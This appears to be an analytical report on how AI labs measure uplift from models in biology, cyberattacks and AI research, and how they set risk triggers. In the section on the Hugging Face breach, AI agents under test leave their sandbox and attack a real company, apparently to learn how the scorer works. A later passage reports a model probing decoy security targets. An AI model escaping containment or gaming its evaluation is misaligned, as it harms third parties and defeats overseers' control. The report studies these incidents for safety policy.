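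But a step that 60% of people complete within the deadline isn't much of a bottleneck. If only 20% finished the step that mattered most, the lab would need 330 participants to detect a doubled rate. That is still a large reduction, and the lab could lower the number further by supplying the materials from earlier steps, so that nobody fails for an unrelated reason, or by allowing more time. It could also measure the time to an intermediate milestone that more people reach, although that milestone would be further from the harm.

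The calculation also depends on a guess about how many people will finish. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, 75 people per group would have been enough. The observed rate was far lower, and they calculate that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A pilot study can improve the guess, though their own pilot overestimated the completion rate.

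The conventional 80% power is also questionable for a safety trigger, because it accepts a one-in-five chance of missing the effect the lab is looking for. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and they call for at least 95% power. Detecting a doubled rate then takes 109 completions instead of 66. They also say that a lab claiming a model has no important effect should show that the effect lies within bounds it set beforehand. A result of "no significant difference" can mean only that too few people finished, and a lab that took it as reassurance would be repeating the mistake of counting missing evidence as evidence of safety.

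### What the clock leaves out

The median can stay the same while the success rate changes a lot. Suppose the three slowest finishers in the invented model group had failed instead. The median would still be 15 days and the ratio still 2, but the model group would have had five successes, the same as the internet group. The model would have made the faster people faster without increasing the number who succeeded. That is a very different result for a trigger based on how many people could carry out a step, so a lab should always report the success rate alongside the time.

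Time-to-completion also doesn't distinguish work that barely met the standard from work that far exceeded it. The lab can capture this difference by recording a quality score, such as the yield or purity of a sample.

Time-to-completion counts failed attempts only by the time they take. In the 2025 trial, participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the laboratory supplied the materials. Someone working illicitly would have to pay for each failure and might attract attention when buying more supplies. If two people each took 20 days, but one succeeded on the second attempt and the other on the tenth, they would not be equally likely to succeed outside the trial. A trial should therefore count attempts as well as days, as Hong and colleagues did. Their trial left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so its times cover only part of the time a real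 project would take.

### Human correction

A fast result also does not show whose skill produced it. A team that finishes in ten days might have followed good advice from the model, or it might have spent much of that time repairing bad advice. The June 2026 proposal's other measure, the degree of human correction, could distinguish these cases, though the proposal does not define it in detail. In one workable version, the model does a task, such as planning a harmless experiment or finding out why one failed, and a qualified person then repairs the work until it meets a defined standard. The lab records the number of interventions, the severity of each problem, and the minutes of expert time spent.

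The lab needs all three because each can mislead by itself. A count gives a misspelt label the same weight as an error that would ruin the experiment. Expert minutes can understate a fatal error that a specialist notices and fixes in seconds. A severity scale might separate problems that are cosmetic, that would cause a delay, and that would make the work fail. It would also help to record who could have made each repair, because CB-2 concerns a model that can substitute for scarce experts. A flaw that any recent PhD would catch therefore matters much less than one that only a world-leading specialist would notice.

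Severity is a matter of judgement, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that gaps in knowledge and bias can make human raters inconsistent. At least two experts should therefore grade the same work separately, using written examples of each grade and without knowing which model produced it. The lab then checks how far their agreement exceeds chance. Suppose two graders each call 70% of corrections minor and 30% serious, and they agree on 80% of them. They would agree on 58% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. With agreement that modest, the lab should clarify its scale before tying a trigger to it.

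A low correction count can also mean that the experts missed errors. The lab can estimate how often they miss errors by planting known mistakes in some of the work and counting how many they find.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone results are particularly useful for measuring how much human correction adds. Suppose one model's work passes 30% of the time unaided and 85% after an expert corrects it, while its successor's passes 80% unaided and 87% corrected. An expert team might take about as long with either model, so a trial that timed only such teams could miss the improvement in unaided work. But a group without an expert could do far more with the second model.

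This makes correction a good measure for CB-2, where the question is how much expertise the team still has to supply. It is less suitable for CB-1, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, so a novice who corrects nothing may have followed bad instructions. Completion time and the share who succeed are better evidence for novices.

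## What have trials with people found so far?

Researchers have published few uplift trials on biological risk, and in most of them participants wrote plans or looked up information without entering a laboratory. Hong and colleagues say that earlier hands-on studies were rare and either very short or limited to about ten people. Few trials of either kind measured time, so the data needed to apply a time-based trigger would often have been missing.

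### Plans on paper

In early 2024, OpenAI published a study of 100 people who worked on questions about creating a biological threat, some with only the internet and some with GPT-4 as well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes the gain in accuracy from GPT-4 as mild at most and not statistically significant. OpenAI also recorded how long people took, which is data a time-based trigger could have used. The review also cites an exercise by RAND, an American research institute, which found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without a model's help.

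Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers, describes the design. Groups of eight to ten contract workers had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared.

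Everyone in the trial had the same two days, so it measured how good the plans were, not how quickly people could produce them. Its results could have set off a trigger based on the ratio of the two groups' scores, but not one based on time. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Anthropic has used such ratios in its uplift studies. But a ratio from groups this small is imprecise. As an invented example, suppose nine people without the model average 25 points out of 100, nine people with it average 50, and the standard deviation in each group is 20. The ratio is 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.6. A lab that set a limit of 3 would also need to say in advance whether the limit applied to the estimate or to the top of the interval.

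Anthropic set a numerical threshold for another test of Opus 4, which compared the model directly with people. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and in the summer of 2024 three groups answered them: novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the field, and people with doctorates in it. Anthropic used the model's answers to represent those of a novice with AI help. To reach the threshold, the model had to match or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions, which meant at least 27. Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17, one fewer than an earlier Claude model.

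Anthropic considered the score unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand, so although 17 is clearly less than 27, the result did not settle what the company should do. It activated the ASL-3 protections anyway, calling the step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

### Novices in a laboratory

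Written plans leave out manual skill, which is often what an untrained person lacks. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, who had never done hands-on biology lab work. Over about three days, each tried to put a supplied piece of DNA into bacteria and get them to make a protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

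Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend time to complete a task as an objective measure, but they report their results as passes and fails, so a time-based trigger would again have had no data. Some participants said o1's long answers slowed them down.

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. The main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models considerably reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them.

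The individual tasks are more informative. In the table, the time saved is the difference in restricted mean time, and a negative figure means the group with models was slower.

| Task | Finished with internet only | Finished with models too | Average time saved with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 3.3 days |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 6.0 days |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −0.4 days |
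| Producing virus | 12% | 18% | 1.4 days |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 0.8 days |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −0.1 days |

Only the six days saved in growing cells were statistically significant. Among people who succeeded at that task, those with models also needed fewer attempts, typically three instead of four.

The virus task shows a weakness of measuring average time. When a step stops most people, a model could noticeably improve the odds of success but hardly change the average. In this task, the success rate was about one and a half times as high with models, though so few people succeeded that the difference could be chance. The average time fell by only 1.4 days out of 39, because more than 80% of each group never finished and were counted as having taken the full period.

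Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, because too few people completed each task. They estimate that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, knowing that few people had finished.

The evidence of benefit is more consistent for partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, such as requesting the correct materials, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would give, because someone who never starts a task misses every later step in it, so a group in which more people start will tend to stay ahead. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability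 that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Models probably helped people progress, although most of the people who had them still didn't finish.

### Which triggers would have fired

No lab had tied a trigger to this trial, but we can check whether some simple triggers would have fired. The levels below are illustrative and aren't anyone's policy.

| Illustrative trigger | What the trial found | Would it have fired? |
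|---|---|---|
| Any significant time saving on the core sequence | 0.1 days slower | No |
| Any significant time saving on growing cells | 6.0 days saved | Yes |
| At least five days saved on growing cells, with 95% confidence | A 95% interval of 1 to 11 days | No |
| Typical person twice as fast at growing cells | Median of 31 days instead of 45, a ratio of 1.45 | No |
| Typical person 1.5 times as fast at any task | A ratio of 1.5 for pipetting | Yes, barely |

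Both triggers that fired were for tasks that most people could do without a model. Nearly four in five people with only the internet learned to pipette accurately, and more than half managed to grow the cells. The trial found no clear time savings on the tasks that stopped most people. A warning level for a bottleneck would therefore not have been reached, although the trial was too small to show that this would have been the correct result.

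A lab that tests many steps also has to account for chance results. If models made no difference and the five tasks were independent, at least one task would still show a significant time saving about 12% of the time. The usual strict correction would require a P value below 0.01 on each task, which the result for growing cells (P = 0.02) would not meet. Hong and colleagues made no such correction because they considered each task a test of a separate skill. Vaccaro and colleagues want safety researchers to correct leniently, because strict corrections can hide real dangers. They also want both the corrected and uncorrected results published, so a trigger has to specify which one it uses.

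The answer also depends on how a lab treats uncertainty. The estimate of 1.4 for a typical task is below a doubling, but the interval includes a doubling, so a lab that had promised to act unless it could rule one out would have had to act. The interval does, however, exclude a fivefold improvement, which Vaccaro and colleagues offer as an example of the smallest effect that might concern a safety researcher. The trial could therefore have reassured a lab that set its limit at five, at least about novices using the models of mid-2025.

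Those novices may not have got the most out of the models. Despite their training course, 40% of them never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because video teaches hand movements better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

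Models seem to help novices more when the whole task is on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study of eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That figure and the 1.4 measure different things, but the gap is large enough to support treating knowledge and hands-on work separately, as the June 2026 proposal suggests. A trigger that averaged the two could miss a large effect on planning if the effect on hands-on work was small.

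### Experts working with Mythos 5

As of June 2026, the most striking claim about time saved came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5. In the plant-disease exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a partner skilled at using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5.

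Sixteen hours is two working days, so the implied speed-up is between 20 and 48 times. But the system card does not specify whether the graders meant days for a team of two or for one person. If they meant one person, the speed-up halves, because a pair working for two days uses four person-days.

| Graders' estimate without AI | Ratio if they meant a team's days | Ratio if they meant one person's days |
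|---|---|---|
| 40 days (lowest) | 20 | 10 |
| 72.5 days (average) | 36 | 18 |
| 95 days (highest) | 48 | 24 |

These figures would have set off almost any time-based trigger at a lab that accepted them. But nobody measured how long the work took without the model. The graders read finished strategies and estimated how long people would have needed to produce them, and their estimates differ by a factor of more than two. A strategy's length could easily mislead a grader, since a model can produce in minutes a level of detail that a human team would never have written down.

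Even with a trigger set at a doubling, the result would be reversed only if the graders had overestimated the time at least fivefold, because the ratio is 10 on the least favorable reading. Experts sometimes make errors that large. Before the 2025 laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core sequence, about five times the share who did. Predicting a success rate is different from estimating working days, but the example is a reason to check a large estimated effect before relying on it.

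A lab could check it without paying people to work for 72 days. The lab could give a few similar pairs the same task with no AI tools, a defined standard to reach, and a limit of ten working days. If the pairs with the model reached that standard in two days and none of the others reached it in ten, the lab would have measured a ratio of at least 5 in that sample. Stopping at ten days would leave the exact ratio unknown, but the lab wouldn't need it for a trigger set at 2 or 3.

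The exercise was also meant to test whether the model can replace specialist knowledge. Three of the six biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. If specialist knowledge made no difference with the model and the ranking were pure luck, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result is compatible with the model having made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge, but six pairs are too few to establish that. Because no pairs worked without the model, the exercise also can't show that specialists would otherwise have done better on this task.

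Two further trials of Mythos 5 dealt directly with weapons. In the biological trial, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled model user, wrote scenarios with catastrophic potential. They rated the model's help as moderate to high at most stages, though every plan had critical gaps when examined closely. All five teams had the model, so there was no comparison group, and the ratings rest on the teams' opinions of how they would have done without it.

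The chemical trial did have a control group. Seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three with only the internet, each working alone. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant uplift over the control group, and that the help was typically moderate. A trial of ten people can give a convincing result only if the two groups' scores hardly overlap. Comparing each person who had the model with each person who didn't gives 21 pairs, and a standard one-sided rank test reaches significance only if the person without the model scores higher in no more than two of them. Anthropic doesn't give the individual scores, so an outsider can't tell how far apart the groups were.

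Anthropic published no completion times for either trial, so a time-based trigger would have had no data to use. Yet in its reasoning about known weapons, the company says the model can provide information specific enough "to save even domain experts substantial time", without saying how much time is "substantial". Anthropic could have measured the time saved by recording how long each chemist took to reach a fixed standard.

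These exercises also produced much of the information needed to measure how much people had to correct the model. Chemists had to check its arithmetic by hand. They found that it presented invented figures as confidently as ones it had looked up, so they could tell them apart only by redoing the calculations. Biologists repeatedly made the model revise or withdraw optimistic plans, and they found occasional errors that would have been catastrophic if nobody had caught them. Anthropic describes these corrections in words. If its testers had also counted and graded them, the company could have compared Mythos 5 with its next model on the same scale.

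### Results arrive after newer models

The 2025 laboratory trial was partly out of date before it ended. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, then got GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the last session. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. By June, Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, all newer than any model the participants had used.

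Adding new models during a trial keeps it realistic but makes the result harder to interpret. The people who finished early had used different models from the people who finished late, so the trial measured the help available over one summer, not the effect of any single model. A lab that kept the same model throughout could measure that model's effect more clearly, but it might have replaced the model by the time it had the result.

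The delay matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If a trial shows that a model saves people a dangerous amount of time, its successors will probably save at least as much, so the lab can act on the old result. But a finding of little effect is weak evidence about the next model. The trial was most reassuring about DNA assembly, where the models saved no time, probably because they made mistakes about sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer mistakes in this kind of analysis, so the DNA assembly result may have been the first to go out of date.

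Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with forecasts. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift changes as benchmark scores rise, then predict each new model's uplift from its scores. They would run a new trial as a spot check or when the prediction passed a preset limit. This would make trials more useful, but it requires many comparable trials. Existing studies use different tasks, participants and measures, and Vaccaro and colleagues criticize them for small samples and missing control groups. In addition, the models in the 2025 trial were chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks but made little difference to how many novices finished.

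Another way to save time is to reuse the human results. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given the same RNA design problem to 57 skilled people, with instructions to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Anthropic can compare each new model with that group without recruiting anyone. On the prediction part of the problem, Mythos 5's average score was above the 90th percentile of the participants. That test compares a model with people, so it doesn't measure uplift. But a lab could keep the results of an internet-only group and recruit only people to use the new model. Without random assignment, though, a difference between the groups might arise because the later volunteers were more capable or the internet had changed, rather than because the model helped.

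### What shorter trials would give up

A lab could also shorten the trial by testing one step. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into independent segments, so that a person who fails one can still attempt the next. In the 2025 trial, people had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce virus, so fewer people attempted the later step. A lab could avoid this by giving everyone working materials at the start of each segment, which would also let it test several segments at once with different volunteers.

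When a trial gives participants fresh materials at each step, nobody has to complete the whole process. An error that passes the check at one step can still ruin a later one, and this kind of trial will never detect that. Short trials could therefore overstate what people can achieve with a model like Mythos 5, which tends to miss how errors compound.

Some steps can't be made much shorter. The typical person with a model needed 31 days to grow cells. A shorter trial might stop after the first of the three regrowths. In the 2025 trial, 75% of people with models and 65% of those without got that far, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stopping there would have saved time but missed the study's clearest result.

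Short trials also give more weight to early results. In the DNA task, the first requests for materials came sooner, but the correct requests did not. A trial that ended after a few days could have recorded the quicker first requests as a success.

The choice of step matters as much as the length. With the same 153 people and the same models, a lab would have reported a saving of six days if it had tested only growing cells, and no saving if it had tested only assembling DNA. A lab that uses single-step trials as triggers should therefore choose the steps before it knows which ones its model is good at, and should have some evidence that an attacker would get stuck on those steps.

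## Is the choice different for cyberattacks and automated AI research?

In biology, a lab has to test single steps because nobody is allowed to run the whole process. That limit mostly doesn't apply to cyberattacks, because a lab can build its own network, let a model attack it from start to finish, and see whether the attack works. Automated AI research is harder to test than biology because a company can only measure how fast it progressed afterwards.

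### A complete attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has them attack ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. One range requires 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later version completed them all in 6 of 10.

Here the measure is nearly the same as the outcome, so nobody has to combine separate judgements about each step. If assessors had been 80% confident that the model could complete each of 32 independent steps, their confidence in the whole attack would have been below 0.1%, and they would have dismissed a model that in fact finished three times in ten. A complete run also shows errors that carry over from one step to the next, and whether the model recovers from them.

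Complete runs can also reveal improvements that are hard to see in step-by-step scores. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish 3 of 10 attempts, and about 98.4% to finish 6 of 10. A trigger tied to the average score per step would hardly register this gain of two percentage points, even though the number of completed attacks would double.

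Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the first result and from 26% to 88% for the second. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still beat the earlier one by at least this much about 18% of the time. Showing that the success rate is low would take even more attempts. Ten straight failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and bringing that limit below 5% takes 59. But a lab can get more attempts by paying for more computing time.

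The range had no active defenders, but a real network might have staff who notice the intruder and cut off access. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of catching the attack at each step. An attacker would get through 32 steps unnoticed about 19% of the time, so a model that finishes 60% of undefended attempts would finish about 12%. Failed attempts would also matter more, because they might alert the defenders to later ones.

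The builders of a simulated network also make sure that a route through it exists, while a well-maintained real network might not have one that the model can find. Many real networks are poorly maintained, so a simulation could either overstate or understate the model's ability to attack real targets. Taking over a network also comes before the final harm, which depends on what the attacker does with the access. A lab can reduce some of these gaps by hiring defenders or building a more realistic network, but it has no comparable way to make a harmless virus task more like an attack.

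Labs can use the same kind of test to check a safeguard. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The public version, Fable 5, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because its classifiers pass cyber requests to that weaker model. Anthropic could therefore measure both the dangerous ability and how much of it remained available to ordinary users. Anthropic considers getting past the classifiers extremely difficult but not impossible.

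### OpenAI's path from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it meets either of two harder conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, without human intervention.
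- It can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's process already includes measurable triggers. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Slower investigations, including expert testing, then check those results. The final decision rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a test score can start an investigation but not decide its outcome.

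GPT-6 Astra went through this process in under a month. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that takes actions with software tools). It took these steps while still uncertain whether Astra had Critical capability, as Anthropic does with CB-1.

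OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the company's first model at that level. The table lists the main evidence.

| Test | Result for Astra |
|---|---|
| ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for known flaws | A perfect score |
| An internal version with 20 serious flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | Ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with less output, and found and used two unknown flaws |
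| Expert-led testing of a well-protected browser | Turned unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file |
| Expert-led testing of a well-protected operating system | Combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control |

The perfect score on ExploitBench was probably the least informative result. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model might have seen the same flaws in training, and built the newer set to reduce that problem. ExploitBench also tests known flaws, while the Critical threshold is about unknown ones.

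The other results are much closer to the harm. Astra found flaws in real software, and its testers could see that the exploits worked because they gave Astra control of the machine. The testers could do this check safely on their own computers, whereas no lab could check a dangerous biological design this directly. OpenAI began reporting the two flaws from the benchmark test to the software's maintainers.

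Even so, OpenAI had to use judgement to decide whether these results met the threshold. The Critical definition requires success against "many" systems, at all levels of severity, without human intervention. The company described attacks on one browser and one operating system in tests led by experts, and did not report how much the experts guided the model. It generalised from these few demanding cases, which seems reasonable because waiting until Astra had broken into many critical systems would have made the threshold useless as a warning.

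A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, raised the concern that a model might go quickly from High to Critical in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, so the High threshold gave about seven months' warning.

OpenAI hadn't finished deciding which safeguards a Critical model would require. In April 2025, it promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. It then designated Astra as Critical without publishing an update. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and kept larger runs on hold, but it restarted the largest run on August 28, four days before the designation.

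Whether this met the promise depends on what counts as specifying a standard. In the September announcement, OpenAI said that its safeguards must reliably stop people from using Astra for the attacks in the Critical definition, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. It judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, based partly on tests in which people tried to get around the model's training. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in these tests, and Sol refused 59%. But OpenAI had not published a refusal rate that a Critical model must reach, so outsiders could see an improvement without knowing whether it was enough.

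### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, before OpenAI had raised any public concern about Astra's cyber level, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

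OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. If so, the breach does not prove that Astra had already reached the Critical threshold and that OpenAI recognised it too late. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model carried out the breach and that OpenAI was not monitoring it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's announcements about Astra do not name the models that took part.

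In a later test, OpenAI placed decoy targets in the security systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its assigned problem. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This makes it plausible that a model like Sol would behave as the agents did in July, but it doesn't establish that Sol was one of them.

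The breach therefore can't show that OpenAI was slow to designate Astra, but it does show that a real attack can happen before a lab has rated any model Critical. Such an attack doesn't necessarily mean a model should have been rated Critical, because the High threshold already covers complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Even after a completed attack, OpenAI would have to judge how well protected Hugging Face was and whether the agents' strategy was new to decide whether the breach also met the Critical definition.

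The decoy test also shows that a more capable model can behave better, since Astra was the more capable attacker but the better behaved. A cyber range measures whether a model can carry out an attack, but the harm in July also depended on the agents doing something nobody had asked for and on a test environment that failed to contain them. A stricter capability trigger would have helped only if it had led to better containment or monitoring in the July test.

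OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models its staff were using and on its most advanced training runs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. This simple trigger compares a new model with an existing one, though OpenAI did not specify which tests it uses to decide whether the new model is "at least as capable". The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

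The breach also shows a risk of testing the outcome directly. A realistic cyber test gives a capable model tools, hard targets and freedom to act, so if containment fails, the test can become a real attack. Labs that want to tie triggers to complete attacks need strong isolation before they know how capable the model is.

### A research threshold that works in hindsight

OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement, its term for AI that accelerates AI research, are harder for a lab to test in advance. A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can recursively improve AI systems, which OpenAI defines by either of two indicators.

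The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator requires a model to cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks. The company must also be able to sustain this pace for several months.

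Requiring the speedup to last several months makes the indicator more reliable but delays it. If "several months" means six, a lab progressing at five times the 2024 rate would make 30 months' worth of progress at the old rate, or six or seven model generations at four weeks each, before the trigger fires. If it means three, the lab would still make 15 months' worth. Waiting helps rule out a single lucky discovery, but the danger OpenAI describes is that capabilities will grow too quickly for its oversight to keep up.

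*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar calculation and puts the progress at roughly three years. It also argues that neither indicator can be measured as written. To apply the lagging indicator, a lab would have to decide which models are a generation apart, find an equivalent improvement from 2024, compare how long each took, and show that AI caused the difference. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to compare releases. The leading indicator also lacks a test. Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and OpenAI doesn't specify which abilities would make an agent a superhuman research scientist.

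The essay supports its case with an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the efficiency of training methods doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval), a roughly threefold range. Improvements made after a model's initial training are even harder to measure, and the critique concludes that OpenAI's fivefold acceleration might be within the existing uncertainty.

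That last claim may be too strong. Suppose a lab's estimates of the 2024 rate and the new rate were each as uncertain as Epoch's, with independent errors. If the lab estimated a fivefold acceleration, the 95% interval would run from about 2.2 to 11, so it could be confident that progress had sped up. If it estimated a doubling, the interval would run from about 0.9 to 4.5, which includes no change. A fivefold acceleration is easier to detect than a twofold one, but a trigger set there allows much more progress first. An estimate based on only a few months of new models would probably be less certain than Epoch's.

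OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the critique, but its framework suggests a partial defence. The company can use judgement where a definition is incomplete, either indicator is enough to meet the definition, and work on safeguards should start once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. A model should also reach the High threshold before the Critical one. But for self-improvement, OpenAI requires only stronger security at High. The next measure is a halt at Critical, so a vague definition of Critical could delay the one decision that would slow the research.

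The critique raises two objections that better measurement wouldn't fix. The first is that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement, which left the company to judge its own progress. The second is that OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The critique treats this exception as an escape hatch, even though the framework requires OpenAI to confirm what the competitor has done, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

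The essay proposes a more concrete trigger, in which an independent body would require a halt once a model's 50% time horizon passed two months. The time horizon, a measure developed by METR, is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The threshold is two months because a good researcher might need about that long to write a paper for a leading AI conference. By the essay's estimate, a model would reach that level in roughly two years if time horizons doubled about every three and a half months.

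This trigger is easier to state than OpenAI's, but nobody can yet measure it reliably. METR warned in May 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than 20 times as long. To use the trigger, METR or another group would need a large set of much longer tasks, with human completion times for comparison. Independent evaluators could start building those tasks now, but to apply OpenAI's lagging indicator, they would first have to ask OpenAI what "generational" means.

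### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic sets a lower threshold for acceleration, at a sustained doubling of the rate of AI progress that it can attribute to AI. It looks partly at the slope of a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Such an index assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the known results, so models can be compared even when they were tested on different benchmarks.

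Anthropic plots the index scores of its most capable models by date and fits a straight line, whose slope is the number of points gained per year. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.7, it used eight data points up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and was less capable, so it did not advance the frontier or directly affect the comparison of slopes.

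Anthropic tests for a doubling by comparing the recent slope with the earlier one, so the result depends on when the recent period starts. The table uses Anthropic's slope and the 5.8-point jump, but the starting dates are hypothetical, and the calculation treats the index as being on the earlier trend line at each starting date.

| Length of the recent period | Gain expected at the old rate | Gain including the jump | Ratio of slopes |
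|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.5 points | 10.3 points | 2.3 |
| 8 months | 9.1 points | 14.9 points | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 13.6 points | 19.4 points | 1.4 |

The same model would exceed a doubling over the shortest period and fall well below it over the longest. A lab that ties a trigger to the slope should therefore decide in advance which period to use, which benchmarks to include in the index, and how many new models are needed to show that a change has lasted.

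Even a reliable doubling wouldn't show that AI caused it. Anthropic might have bought more computing power or hired more researchers, or one of its staff might have had an unusually good idea. Unlike an uplift trial, this comparison has no control group working without Claude, so somebody has to judge how much of the progress would have happened anyway.

The test can also make the opposite error. If research is getting harder, AI might be making a growing contribution while total progress follows its earlier trend. The slope would then stay the same, and the test would miss the acceleration it is meant to find.

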